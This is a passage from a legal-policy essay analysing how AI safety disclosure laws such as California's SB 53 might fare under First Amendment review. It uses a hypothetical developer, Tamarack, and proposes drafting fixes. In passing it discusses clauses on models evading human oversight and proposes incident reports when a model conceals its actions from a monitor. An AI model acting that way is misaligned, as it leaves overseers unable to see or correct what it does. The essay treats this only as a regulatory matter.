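| Security and internal governance | Two employees approve every copy | Disclosure of existing moderation policies | Good |
| Reasons for changing the framework | "We raised the limit because we made the questions easier" | Reasons for a drug-price increase | Fairly good |
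| Results of assessments | The model answered 134 of 200 questions | A company's own emissions | Fairly good |
| Managing the risk that a model evades oversight | "We consider this risk remote" | Content moderation in the state's categories | Uncertain |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | "With its filter, the model is unlikely to help cause mass deaths" | Climate-risk report | Poor |

In the first four rows, Tamarack describes something it has done or does now. Morrison Foerster similarly explains the climate ruling as distinguishing between reporting past operational data and making predictions or value judgments. A court could uphold these clauses as facts about Tamarack's own product, just as the court in the climate case upheld the rule on a company's own emissions.

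The state must first persuade the court that the statements are commercial speech. In the training-data case, the trial judge reasoned that buyers need the information to decide whether they will use xAI's model "or rely on information produced by" it (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). That reasoning applies better to a list of languages than to a biological-weapons score, because a novelist choosing a chatbot, for example, has little reason to care whether the model could help someone else grow a pathogen.

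California could instead argue that investors need the disclosures, as it did with emissions. A company whose model contributed to a mass killing might not survive the lawsuits, so investors would want to know about its test results and safeguards. But the Ninth Circuit also found the link between suppliers' emissions and investment decisions "too attenuated", as WilmerHale quotes it. Developers would argue that the link between a rare catastrophe and investment decisions is just as weak. The state's position seems better because Tamarack's score describes its own product, but requiring the score is on weaker legal ground than requiring the release date.

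The oversight clause raises the problem that X had with the word "misinformation". Researchers disagree about whether a model escaping human control is a serious prospect or a fanciful idea, and a developer that thinks it fanciful must still explain how it manages the danger. The developer can write that it considers the danger remote, which makes the clause easier to defend than one requiring agreement. But X could also have reported that it had no policy, and the court did not think this removed the pressure to adopt the state's framing of the subject.

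The risk summary most resembles the climate-risk report, though California could point to two differences. Tamarack would be forecasting what its own product might do, not how future laws and public opinion might affect its business, and it would not necessarily have to say what its business ought to value. But most such summaries will include a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, and people disagree about how much danger to the public a company may accept.

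The lack of agreed measures also counts against the state here, though at a later stage of the analysis than developers sometimes suggest. In the climate case, the court chose strict scrutiny first, and then counted the unreliable figures for suppliers' emissions against California because inaccurate reports served the state's interest poorly. A court could say the same of a forecast if two competent developers would reach different results.

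The pending xAI appeal will probably settle more about the duties at the top of the table than those at the bottom. According to Transformer, California and an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, want lenient, rational-basis review, while xAI wants strict scrutiny. A ruling for California would make it safer to require basic facts about a model, but not necessarily forecasts, because the training-data law doesn't require any. A broad ruling for xAI could invalidate almost everything in the table.

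### Whether political controversy is enough

AI risk has become a political subject. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reports that campaigners sued in November 2026 to stop development of more powerful models. A developer defending that suit could object that SB 53 makes it publish statements its opponents will quote. Tamarack's admission that its model exceeded the limit would be an obvious exhibit.

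If controversy alone were the test, this objection would also apply to nuclear power, which was politically divisive for decades, and to the climate reports that survived in November, which concern one of the most contested subjects in American politics. Courts have been more troubled by a duty to take a side than by a duty to give facts that one side can use. Controversy still makes it harder for the state to invoke the lenient *Zauderer* test, especially for a forecast, since courts have treated scientific disagreement about cancer warnings as a form of controversy.

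Some free-speech advocates also side with safety advocates in this dispute. The Knight Institute, which defends free expression, supports California in the training-data case. Transformer reports that First Amendment scholars and the Electronic Privacy Information Center were among almost 30 signatories of another brief on the same side. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the group that filed it, thinks one could plausibly say that xAI opposes any government disclosure requirement for AI. That is an opponent's reading, but xAI's legal theory would count against many such requirements.

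### Drafting choices

A legislature could keep most of what these laws do while relying on their best precedents. It could begin by giving each of the duties that SB 53 puts in one sentence its own section. It could also provide that if a court blocks publication, developers must file the framework with the Attorney General in confidence, so that the state could still enforce the duty to follow it.

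The most valuable change would be to replace the risk summary with facts. Tamarack would publish the tests it ran, the scores, the limits it had set beforehand, and the safeguards it added. For example, it might report that the model answered 134 questions, above the limit of 120, that it then installed a filter, and that an outside laboratory got 9 dangerous answers past the filter in 200 attempts. Readers could judge the danger for themselves. Tamarack would keep its own forecast in a file that an auditor or the state could request. This is consistent with what Sokhansanj and Arnold advise, which is to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect them to a product, and avoid imposing the government's view of a contested issue.

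The change would deprive the public of Tamarack's opinion of its own model, which nobody outside the company is better placed to give. Tamarack could also choose easy questions. The state could prevent that by specifying some of the tests, as EPA prescribes a formula for the worst-case release of chlorine. A company can report the result of a prescribed test without giving an opinion about the test. But AI tests become outdated much faster than a formula for chlorine, so the legislature would have to let an agency replace them.

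Similar reasoning applies to incident reports. A bank must report every cash deposit above $10,000, whether or not it suspects anything. A state could likewise require a report whenever a model conceals its actions from a monitor outside a test, without asking whether this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but developers would have less reason to persuade themselves that an incident doesn't count.

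States could also add the underlying duty that most of the older statutes have, such as a requirement to fix a serious danger that a test reveals. This would give states conduct to point to in court, but it would also invite disputes about vagueness. A Lawfare article considers such rules constitutional, though it argues that a state would probably lose if it set standards that no developer could meet or rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them.

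When a law has to require disclosure about a contested danger, it should let the developer use its own terms and explain any disagreement. The clause on models that evade oversight could require the developer to report any measures it takes, and allow "none" as an answer. That would not remove X's objection, but the state would have a narrower question to defend.

A legislature needs evidence that its requirements work. Studies providing such evidence helped California keep its rule on companies' own emissions. California has required developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so researchers could begin to check whether outside criticism has led any developer to test more thoroughly or delay a release.

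Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a court ruling against a badly designed law may make better laws harder to defend. New York may be able to correct some weaknesses soonest, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules. Those rules could specify which tests and scores a developer should report, as far as the statute allows. California and Illinois would probably have to amend their laws.
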